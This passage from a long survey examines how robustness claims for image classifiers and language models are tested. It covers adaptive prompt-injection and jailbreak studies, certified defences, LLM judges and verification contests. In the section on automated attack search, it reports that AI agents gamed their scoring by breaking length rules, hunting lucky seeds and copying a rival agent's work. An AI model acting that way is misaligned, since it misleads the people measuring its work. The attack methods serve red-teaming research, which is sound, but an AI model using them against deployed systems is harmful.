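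AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, became the usual minimum test for image classifiers, and the RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by it. But it isn't adaptive, because it runs the same attacks on every defence. A low score is strong evidence against a defence, while a high score could mean that the defence obstructs those four attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found that only a few outperformed the rest. They recommend testing new defences against attacks other than the ones researchers normally use.

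### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues made a serious attempt to break 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in earlier reports. Some of the defences add protective instructions to the model's prompt, and others train the model on examples of attacks.

The researchers used four kinds of attack: a gradient-based method, a language model that proposed attacks and learned from their scores by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search that kept and varied the best attempts, and an online contest that more than 500 people entered. For each defence, they used whichever attack they expected to work best. They succeeded in over 90% of cases against most of the 12 defences, and they checked every success by hand.

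The gap was large for two of the prompt-based defences. "Spotlighting" marks the trusted text with special symbols, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after any outside material. Both are meant to keep the model on the user's task. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. The evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and the contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

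Part of the gap arises because an attacker who searches gets many tries at each case. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 tries would succeed about 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large budgets, arguing that a defence isn't secure in any strong sense if a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors can break it. That is a fair standard for the claim that a defence stops attacks. But a company that can close an account after a few suspicious messages also needs to know how many tries an attack takes, which the study didn't set out to measure. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how success varies with the attacker's computing effort, but it didn't adapt its three families of attack to the defences, so its results could understate the risk.

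Later studies have mostly confirmed that defences do worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the defences with the best results on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. It tested 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate over all cases would probably be lower. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that got past all eight injection defences it tried. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new injections automatically, succeeded at a meaningful rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attacks.

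*AutoDojo* also shows how a defence can get a good score without doing anything. The fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to stop almost all of them. A defence's results should therefore be reported alongside the undefended model's score.

Evidence of robustness must also include how often the defended model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested several defences on 300 kinds of harmful request. Under adaptive attack, the layered defence still lowered the attack success rate by 29.3 percentage points compared with the undefended model, and the defences ranked in the same order as in the fixed tests. But a simple reminder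 to behave responsibly lowered attack success by 11.7 points for each additional percentage point of harmless prompts wrongly refused, while the layered defence lowered it by only 2.9. The harmless prompts were designed to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would see fewer wrongful refusals.

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran 50,000 attempts that disguised harmful requests in preset ways, and at most 0.2% worked. Adaptive attacks succeeded much more often. Their success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% after a minor update. The rate for an attack that needs only one persuasive message rose from 0.42% to 7.63% with the same update. These rates are far below those that Nasr and colleagues reached, but the models, attacks and budgets all differ, so the comparison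 doesn't show how much of the improvement is real.

Some researchers are now suitably cautious about counting a failed attack as evidence of robustness. *APEX* (2026) proposes a defence for agents and tests it against AutoDojo in one setting. AutoDojo did little better than the original fixed attacks. Including this result would have made the defence look better, but the paper left it out of its stress tests because such a weak attack is a poor test of the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results from an attacker who knows the defence, and names the one defence for which it lacked the resources to build such an attack.

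### What a proof adds

Certified robustness gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while testing with attacks gives an upper limit. If a proof covers 49% of the test images and the model still classifies 60% of the test images correctly under the best known attack, the true robust accuracy is between 49% and 60%, and no future attack within the bound can reduce the model's accuracy on that test set below 49%.

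Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get such a guarantee for any classifier that does well on noisy pictures. Their method builds a new classifier g out of an ordinary one, f:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every pixel value of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
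2. Run f on each copy.
3. Answer with the class that comes up most often.
4. Use the count to calculate p, a figure that the true probability of this class on a noisy copy is very unlikely to fall below.

If p is more than one half, then no change to the input shorter than R can alter the answer of g, where

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. The length of a change is its ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

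The reason is that moving the input a short way also moves the cloud of noisy copies a short way, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the share of copies in the winning class can fall, but never below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, this is about 75% at r = 0.3, so the class still has a clear majority. At r = 0.64 it falls to 50%, and the guarantee ends. The worst case occurs when f is linear and the attacker moves straight towards its boundary, so the formula for R matches the one Ford and colleagues used for the distance from a noisy image to a linear model's nearest error, with p as one minus the error rate.

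Finding the true probability exactly would take infinitely many copies. If 900 of 1,000 copies fall in the winning class, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 agree, the radius can't exceed about 1.23. More copies raise that maximum slowly, and each one requires another run of the model.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers as correct against any change shorter than 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time. But a change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,000 or so values in a 224 by 224 picture, alters each by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Researchers commonly let attacks change each value by up to 8/255, which allows a total length of about 12, roughly 24 times the certified limit.

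The proof also doesn't cover changes that are short by some other measure or are not short at all, such as a sticker, a rotation or a crop. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that extends smoothing to regions of other shapes, as well as several negative results about the method. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so an engineer who certifies g and then installs f to save computing time has no guarantee.

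A certificate means that the model's answer is stable around the input it received, not that the answer is right. An attacker may already have changed that input by more than the certified radius. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) builds altered images for which the smoothed classifier's wrong answer comes with a certificate. Researchers can calculate certified accuracy because they have the true labels and the original pictures, but someone who receives a single picture has neither.

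### What automation changes

Writing an adaptive attack used to take an expert, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". Two projects have since tested how much of this work AI agents can do.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the code of 75 defences for image classifiers, along with 1,000 images and a perturbation bound. Of the defences, 51 came from real research projects and 24 were tidy versions written for a self-study course. An attack succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. In the March 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only about 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

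The agents mostly failed before they could attack a defence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and found gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 of them, and a full attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written with an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, which would make an expert suspect gradient masking, the agents never worked out how to fix it.

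Newer models did better within months. The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that the best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

*Claudini* (2026), released in March, had agents write better general-purpose attack algorithms rather than attack one defence at a time. Each agent had a library of more than 30 published algorithms, a script that scored new ones, and a fixed computing budget. The agent wrote an algorithm, looked at the score and tried again, about a hundred times.

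One target was an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 requests that the agent hadn't seen, the best existing algorithm succeeded 48% of the time and the best new one 80%. Another target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The new algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best existing algorithm succeeded in 82%, even after a program had tuned its settings. The agents had developed these new algorithms without using Meta-SecAlign-70B, by trying to make three unrelated models output random text.

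The agents mostly combined parts of existing algorithms and adjusted the settings rather than inventing new methods, and they did far worse without the library. Some also cheated. After about 95 rounds, one began using longer attack strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds, which improved its score in development but not on the held-out requests. Another found a rival agent running on the same machines and tried to copy its solutions.

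*Claudini* proposes this kind of search as the minimum test for any new defence. This seems sensible, since the search is cheaper than hiring experts and harder for a developer to do half-heartedly. The paper doesn't quite refute Tramèr and colleagues, because its agents improved one family of attacks that need full access to the model's gradients, while the experts of 2020 had to work out which part of each defence to attack. An agent's failure to break a defence still doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

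At least one group of developers has taken up the idea. *Heads of Security* (2026) used a Claudini search, run by GPT-5.6-Sol, against its own defence, which produced a successful branch of attacks. The agent could read everything, including the target model's weights and the defence's internal values. But the developers fixed the computing budget, the length of the attack and the test for success, so the agent couldn't succeed by changing them. They kept back 100 test cases and used them once, at the end.

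### Who decides whether an attack worked

Because a jailbreak has no true label to check the reply against, somebody has to read it and decide whether it is harmful. There are usually too many replies for people to read, so researchers use another language model as the judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against people. It put 100 harmful requests to four models in five different ways and collected 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other widely used judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. One judge was 45% accurate on one model's replies to undisguised requests and 58% accurate on another's.

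Earlier studies had found that automated judges agree closely with people, but the replies in those studies were more ordinary. Attacks distort a model's output, different models write differently, and some subjects are harder to judge. Because of this distribution shift, a good score on one test set didn't carry over to another. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same wrong judgment.

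The sample makes the judges look somewhat less accurate than they are because it contains only replies that one judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. It also can't show how many harmful replies that first judge missed. But researchers count flagged replies as successful attacks, so errors among them directly affect the attack success rate.

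The judge's false alarms matter most for attacks that produce many replies and stop when one is flagged. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200. An attack that collects up to 1,000 replies to each request would then appear to succeed on more than 99% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found an effect of this kind in Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful, so a reported 90% becomes 27% if that share is 30%. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request and using requests that are easier to judge.

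Some results don't depend on an automatic judge. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand, and the Meta-SecAlign test in *Claudini* only looks for a fixed word in the output. A high success rate based on thousands of tries and one automatic judge deserves much less trust.

### Rerunning published experiments

The most direct way to check a result is to run the original code. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years trying this for machine learning papers published at four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues summarise the findings in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026). Of 744 papers, 298 came with code or data. Olszewski's team got 46% of these to run, and only 20% of the code they tested gave the results stated in the paper, which amounts to at most about 60 of the 744 papers.

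A paper's result can be correct even if its code won't run. The AutoAdvExBench team started with 211 defence papers that had public code and, spending a few hours on each, got the code for 46 running. Most of the others failed because of outdated libraries or missing instructions, and the team says it isn't accusing those papers of error. The working code is also a biased sample, since it probably comes from newer and more careful projects.

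Code that runs can still reproduce a mistake, because a defence tested with a weak attack will get the same high score every time anyone repeats the test. Tramèr and colleagues had the code for all thirteen defences they examined, and all thirteen failed. The code was still valuable because it let them study each defence closely enough to attack it.

Arp and colleagues examined 30 security papers for ten common pitfalls in experimental design, including unrepresentative samples, tests done only in the laboratory and unrealistic rates of attack. An unrealistic attack rate can greatly distort the results. Suppose an intrusion detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless traffic. If half of the test data are attacks, 99% of its alarms are real, but on a network where one connection in 10,000 is an attack, only about 1% are.

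## Open problems in image classification and distribution shift

Researchers have stated a few of the field's problems precisely enough that we would recognise a solution. The best known is to build a classifier that labels small photographs as accurately as a person does, even after an attacker has changed every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. After years of work, the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of the attacked photographs.

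### Small bounded changes

The standard test uses the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, each 32 by 32 pixels. The score is accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if somebody has found one. These were each year's best entries on the RobustBench leaderboard as it stood in April 2026:

| Year | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
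| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% without attack and 0% with it. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first two years but by only 8 in the next four, and the list has no entries from 2025 or 2026. Work continues, some of it on smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, compares recent add-on defences that score around 50% on one network design. Leaderboard entries using the same design had reached 58% by 2022.

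If the ranking used only AutoAttack, a different entry would be first. The top network with MeanSparse added scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack, slightly below the network's score without MeanSparse. Another entry drops from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% under the stronger attack.

Would more data and computing power solve the problem? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who also hold the top entry, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. If the artificial pictures were flawless, one formula would reduce to

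$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A bigger network shrinks the term with N and more pictures shrink the term with D, but E stays the same.

The formulas showed that the previous best network was too large and had been trained on too few pictures. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous best.

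In the long-range forecast, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast can't be precise so far beyond the experiments, and it covers only one family of networks and one way of training them. It is a good reason to doubt that scaling up that method will solve the problem, but it gives little evidence of where a better method would level off.

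A developer can also use more computation when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this with models that take both images and text. Better results on ordinary inputs didn't necessarily bring better results under attack. The extra computation could help a great deal if training had already enabled the model to follow security instructions on the attacked inputs, though most of the models tested were small.

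Part of the ceiling near 90% seems to come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their record-setting network, and the people labelled only about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, people would score 90.46% on the whole test. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because too few raters, including GPT-4, recognised the labelled object. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. Without the invalid pictures, the network scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%.

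All three people belonged to the research team, so these figures are rough. The problem may grow as networks improve, because earlier research found that pictures designed to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid pictures from the test and call for attack rules allowing only pictures that still show the labelled object.

Even on the fairer count, people are 17 points ahead. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a geometric explanation. For each class, it considers the set of all possible pictures that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, and estimates how many independent directions the set extends in. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, but real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 effective directions.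 An ordinary network's set for a class such as "cat" extends in about 3,060, so almost any picture is close to one that the network would classify as a cat with high confidence. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets that extended in fewer directions, but even the most robust had about 250.

The measurement method may exaggerate this link. It finds members of the set by starting from random noise and altering it until the network is 90% confident. If the network is easy to fool, the search can stop almost at once, and the pictures keep nearly all the variety of the noise. The number of directions is then partly another measure of how easily the network is fooled. Some pictures from the narrowest sets look like horses, dogs or deer, which is better evidence for the theory. None of the 18 networks was trained to narrow these sets, so whether that would make a network robust is still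 untested.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that making a classifier resistant to small changes must sometimes reduce its accuracy on unaltered pictures. In their artificial example, with figures filled in here, each input has one strong clue, which points to the right one of two classes 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues. Each weak clue is a number that averages 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.87% of the time.

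An attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 can turn the 0.03s into −0.03s, and a classifier that relies on the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is still right 95% of the time under attack, because a shift of 0.06 is too small to reverse that clue. Without an attack, though, it is almost 5 points less accurate than the classifier that uses the average.

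No training method can avoid this. After the attack, an input from one class looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong clue happens to be misleading. A classifier that labels the unaltered input correctly must mislabel the attacked one. If the strong clue is right with probability p and ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

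With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can't exceed 19% under attack.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that, for real photographs, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the training methods rather than from the data. In CIFAR-10, pictures from different classes differ by more than twice the attacker's limit, so a classifier could in principle correctly label every picture and every altered version within that limit.

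A learning algorithm may fail to find a good classifier even when one exists. Montasser proved that any family of classifiers simple enough for ordinary learning (one with finite VC dimension) can also be learned robustly, but that the algorithm may have to return a classifier from outside the family. Adversarial training usually picks one network of a fixed design, so it might miss a solution that a combination of networks could provide.

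Systems that combine an ordinary network with a robust one do well on the leaderboards. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top network has an accuracy of 75.22% without attack and 42.66% under attack. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of the two kinds of network, reaches 83.08% and 41.80%. Its ordinary accuracy is almost 8 points higher and its robust accuracy less than one point lower, though some of the gain may come from extra training data.

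Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the cost for 186 robust models by comparing each with ordinary models. The figures are average losses of ordinary accuracy in percentage points:

| Test | Robust models | Against the same or a similar design | Against the same design only | Against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
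| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

Comparing robust and ordinary models of the same design doesn't quite isolate the effect of adversarial training, although Bunzel says it does. Many of the robust models also learned from millions of artificial images that the ordinary models never had, so the drawbacks of adversarial training may be greater than the table suggests.

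For someone choosing a model today, the best ordinary model is a more useful comparison than the leaderboard's own ordinary network. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the top CIFAR-10 entry is 5.8 points lower (*a*). Under attack, the top entry is about 74 points more accurate (*b*), assuming the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong. By the break-even rule *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*), the top entry is the better choice only if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. Compared with the leaderboard's own ordinary network, the threshold is about 1.5%.

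Today's methods trade ordinary accuracy against robust accuracy, but the best entries have improved on both since 2018, so at least some of the trade-off comes from how people train these networks. A network with 99% ordinary accuracy and human-level robust accuracy would show that none of the trade-off is necessary on this dataset.

### Proofs for larger networks

To certify an answer, a program has to prove that no permitted change x′ to the picture lets another class overtake the right class y. With fᵢ for the network's score for class i, it has to show that

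$$\min_{x'}\ \min_{i \ne y}\ \big(f_y(x') - f_i(x')\big) > 0$$

The open problem is to prove robustness for networks as robust as the best ones tested only with attacks. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the one entry listed as verifiably robust dates from 2020. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, compared with 73.71% measured for the top entry, and its ordinary accuracy is 44.73%.

Randomised smoothing gives better figures, but for a different limit, which applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for lengths up to 0.75, and 12.5% for lengths up to 2. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, the most the leaderboard allows, gives a length of 1.74. A certificate for length 2 therefore covers every change within the leaderboard's limit,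 but the method provides one for only about one picture in eight.

One obstacle is that fast proof methods are imprecise. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out the range of every later unit, layer by layer. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes x, and another computes 1 − x. Their sum is always 1, but the interval method ignores that both depend on x, so it allows any sum from 0 to 2. Errors like this build up through the layers until the final ranges are too wide to prove anything.

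Exact methods split the problem into cases. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the program can treat these two cases separately and get tighter ranges in each. If 50 units could each fall in either case, there are up to about 10¹⁵ combinations, though good programs rule out most of them early.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. For a given input, the true worst-case loss lies between the loss under a known attack and the loss computed from interval ranges. Adversarial training reduces the first of these losses, and certified training reduces the second. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that networks from adversarial training are hard to verify, while those from purely certified training are less accurate on ordinary images.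 Training with more precise bounds has tended to give worse results than training with crude intervals, perhaps because the precise bounds make the loss harder to minimise.

The best recent methods therefore minimize a mixture of the two losses. Melis and colleagues add a teacher, a network already trained adversarially, and train the new network to match the teacher's answers even under attack. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 points over another method that uses a teacher.

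The annual VNN-COMP competition compares programs that prove properties of neural networks. Each program receives a network and a property, such as "no permitted change alters this label", and must prove the property or find a counterexample before time runs out. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 programs and 3,618 problems, some of them about power grids or aircraft collisions rather than images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists seven programs.

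α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with case-splitting on graphics processors, won in both years. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It finished ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT, both of which had made the top three the year before.

The ranking doesn't show how close the field is to a solution, because the best program on each set of problems gets 100 points even if it solved only a few, and the others are scored relative to it. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, tries one standard attack and then computes bounds once, yet it finished ahead of four other programs. Its developer hopes it will expose problem sets that have become too easy.

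Network size remains a barrier. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, and its set had 18 problems, averaging 20 minutes each. The competition's CIFAR-100 networks had at most 3.8 million parameters, while the top network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has more than 316 million.

Rounding can also make two programs disagree when two classes have almost equal scores, because many of the proofs assume exact arithmetic. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, the altered input must obey the limits exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another program's proof.

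A convincing solution would certify something like 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 while keeping ordinary accuracy above 90%.

### Changes outside the bound

A model trained against one kind of change to an image can still fail on another. If a CIFAR-10 image's values are scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 on the change to each value allows a total change with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A limit of 0.5 on that length allows a single value to change by half its range, or about 127 of 255 steps. Each limit allows changes that the other excludes, so a model needs to withstand both kinds.

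The natural measure of robustness to several kinds of attack is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly whichever attack is used. This share can be much lower than the model's accuracy against each attack separately. If a model keeps 60% accuracy against each of two attacks, its accuracy against an attacker who can choose between them could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

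In 2023, Sihui Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack for the benchmark *MultiRobustBench*. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

Training against more attacks takes much more computation. With three ten-step attacks instead of one, each update takes about 31 gradient computations rather than 11. The list of attacks will also never be complete. A good test of a solution would keep several kinds of image change secret until training was over.

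Another approach is to let the classifier reject examples instead of labelling them. Montasser's thesis includes an algorithm called Rejectron, which takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new ones. It trains a classifier, then looks for other classifiers that agree with it on the training data but disagree on the new examples. Where they disagree, the training data don't determine the label, so the algorithm rejects the example.

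The guarantee holds with no limit on how the examples are changed, and it covers natural shift as well as attacks. It bounds the errors and the share of ordinary examples that the algorithm rejects. But an attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering could do so by submitting strange pictures. The algorithm also has to see a batch of new examples before it can judge any of them.

### Natural shift and large pretrained models

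For natural shift, a precise goal is high effective robustness on a kind of data that was absent from training. Effective robustness is accuracy beyond what ordinary models with the same standard score usually reach. Large pretrained models have met the first part of this goal, high effective robustness. In 2021, OpenAI compared CLIP with an ordinary network that had the same 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP scored 88.9% on the paintings and other renditions of ImageNet-R, compared with 37.7% for the ordinary network, and 60.2% on sketches, compared with 25.2%. The gain was much smaller on ImageNetV2's newly collected photographs, where CLIP scored 70.1% and the ordinary network 64.3%.

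The second half is unsolved because we often can't tell whether the data were absent. The Max Planck researchers found that much of CLIP's success on unfamiliar kinds of picture came from similar pictures in its training data. Collecting more kinds of picture is still a good way to make a product work, but it doesn't ensure that it will work with a scanner or road sign that didn't exist when the data were collected. It also doesn't help when the right answer has changed, as with the symptoms of COVID-19.

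Adapting a pretrained model to a particular task can weaken its robustness to distribution shift. When OpenAI fitted CLIP's final layer to ImageNet, the model's accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 9 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly.

Size seems to help as well. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) averaged models' failure rates over six tests, including ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, random disturbances and pictures with shapes drawn over them. The results roughly followed the line

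$$\text{failure rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{number of parameters})$$

so a model with ten times as many parameters failed about 13 points less often. Small models failed almost half the time, and the largest, DINOv2-G, less than 15% of the time. The line would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, so it can't hold for much larger models. An average over six tests can also hide a serious weakness on one of them. Despite the title, none of these six tests searches for the worst small change to each picture as AutoAttack does.

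Pretraining offers little protection when someone searches for inputs that make a model fail. Hesse and colleagues found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all of the models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues applied their geometric test to CLIP and found images that look like random noise to a person, but that CLIP matched with "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as strongly as it typically matches real photographs with simple descriptions. They also found images that matched a string of meaningless letters equally strongly.

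## Open problems in language models and agents

Everyone would recognise a solution to the CIFAR-10 problem, but research on attacks against large language models (LLMs) has no agreed target like it. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this research is not advancing. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of the four who wrote it, had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

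The paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, but its argument is older. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues) cited a version of it in February 2025, and most of its evidence dates from 2024 or earlier. Some of that evidence is now outdated, particularly on how hard it is to find strong attacks.

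### What counts as a successful attack

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Developers want a language model's text to be helpful, honest and harmless, but nobody can turn those goals into a formula. People disagree about what is harmful, and a non-expert often can't tell whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would produce one. Researchers usually have a second language model judge the replies, although such judges can be very unreliable. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence can get a nearly perfect score by filtering replies with a model much like the judge, because it blocks the same replies that the judge would have flagged. Harmful replies that both models miss still reach the user, and the test doesn't count them.

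Anthropic and an outside researcher disagreed over a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic reviewed the researcher's examples and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Which model produced the examples is a matter of fact, but whether the rest show a jailbreak depends on how much help is too much, and there is no agreed standard for that.

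One objection is that language models have made the task simpler. An image classifier must recognize guacamole but never label a cat as guacamole, so the right answer depends on the picture. A chatbot that must never explain how to make explosives can refuse in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and combine the answers, so that no single reply is the forbidden one. The objection is reasonable for a narrow secret such as a password, but much weaker for a whole field of knowledge.

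This problem affects prompt injection least. The attacker usually wants the agent to take a specific action, such as sending an email to a certain address, and a program can check whether it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest with 41 scenarios, in 39 of which a program checked the agent's actions. Most scenarios also required the agent's final message to hide the attack from the user, and a language model judged whether it did.

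### Attackers without a limit

The limit on pixel changes is meant to ensure that a doctored stop sign still shows a stop sign. A similar limit on a user's wording would make no sense, because a chatbot's developer wants it to withhold instructions for a weapon whatever the user types. Researchers therefore let attackers submit any text. This makes results hard to compare, because two teams may test their defences with completely different kinds of text. There is also no agreed rule for excluding trivial attacks, such as pasting in a dangerous text and getting the model to repeat it, which teaches the attacker nothing new.

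Testers of language models have also lost a useful check. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so a failure reveals a faulty test. Schwinn and colleagues note that automatic attacks on language models often fail even without a limit. Testers can therefore learn little from a failure about whether they made a mistake.

Supporters of the new research reply that it deals with the real problem. Critics had complained for years that real attackers don't limit themselves to changing pixels by a few brightness steps. Researchers could have set a similar limit for language models, for instance by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length, but most chose not to. The supporters' reply is a good argument for the work's relevance, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether this year's defence is better than last year's, which is Rando and colleagues' complaint.

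### Six research areas

Rando and colleagues name four more difficulties: training data with unclear boundaries, attacks that are hard to search for, defences without a principled basis, and results that nobody can reproduce because companies keep changing their models. They apply the list to six areas of research.

| Area | What a defence should achieve | Difficulties they don't list for it |
|---|---|---|
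| Jailbreaks | The model never gives forbidden help | Unclear data |
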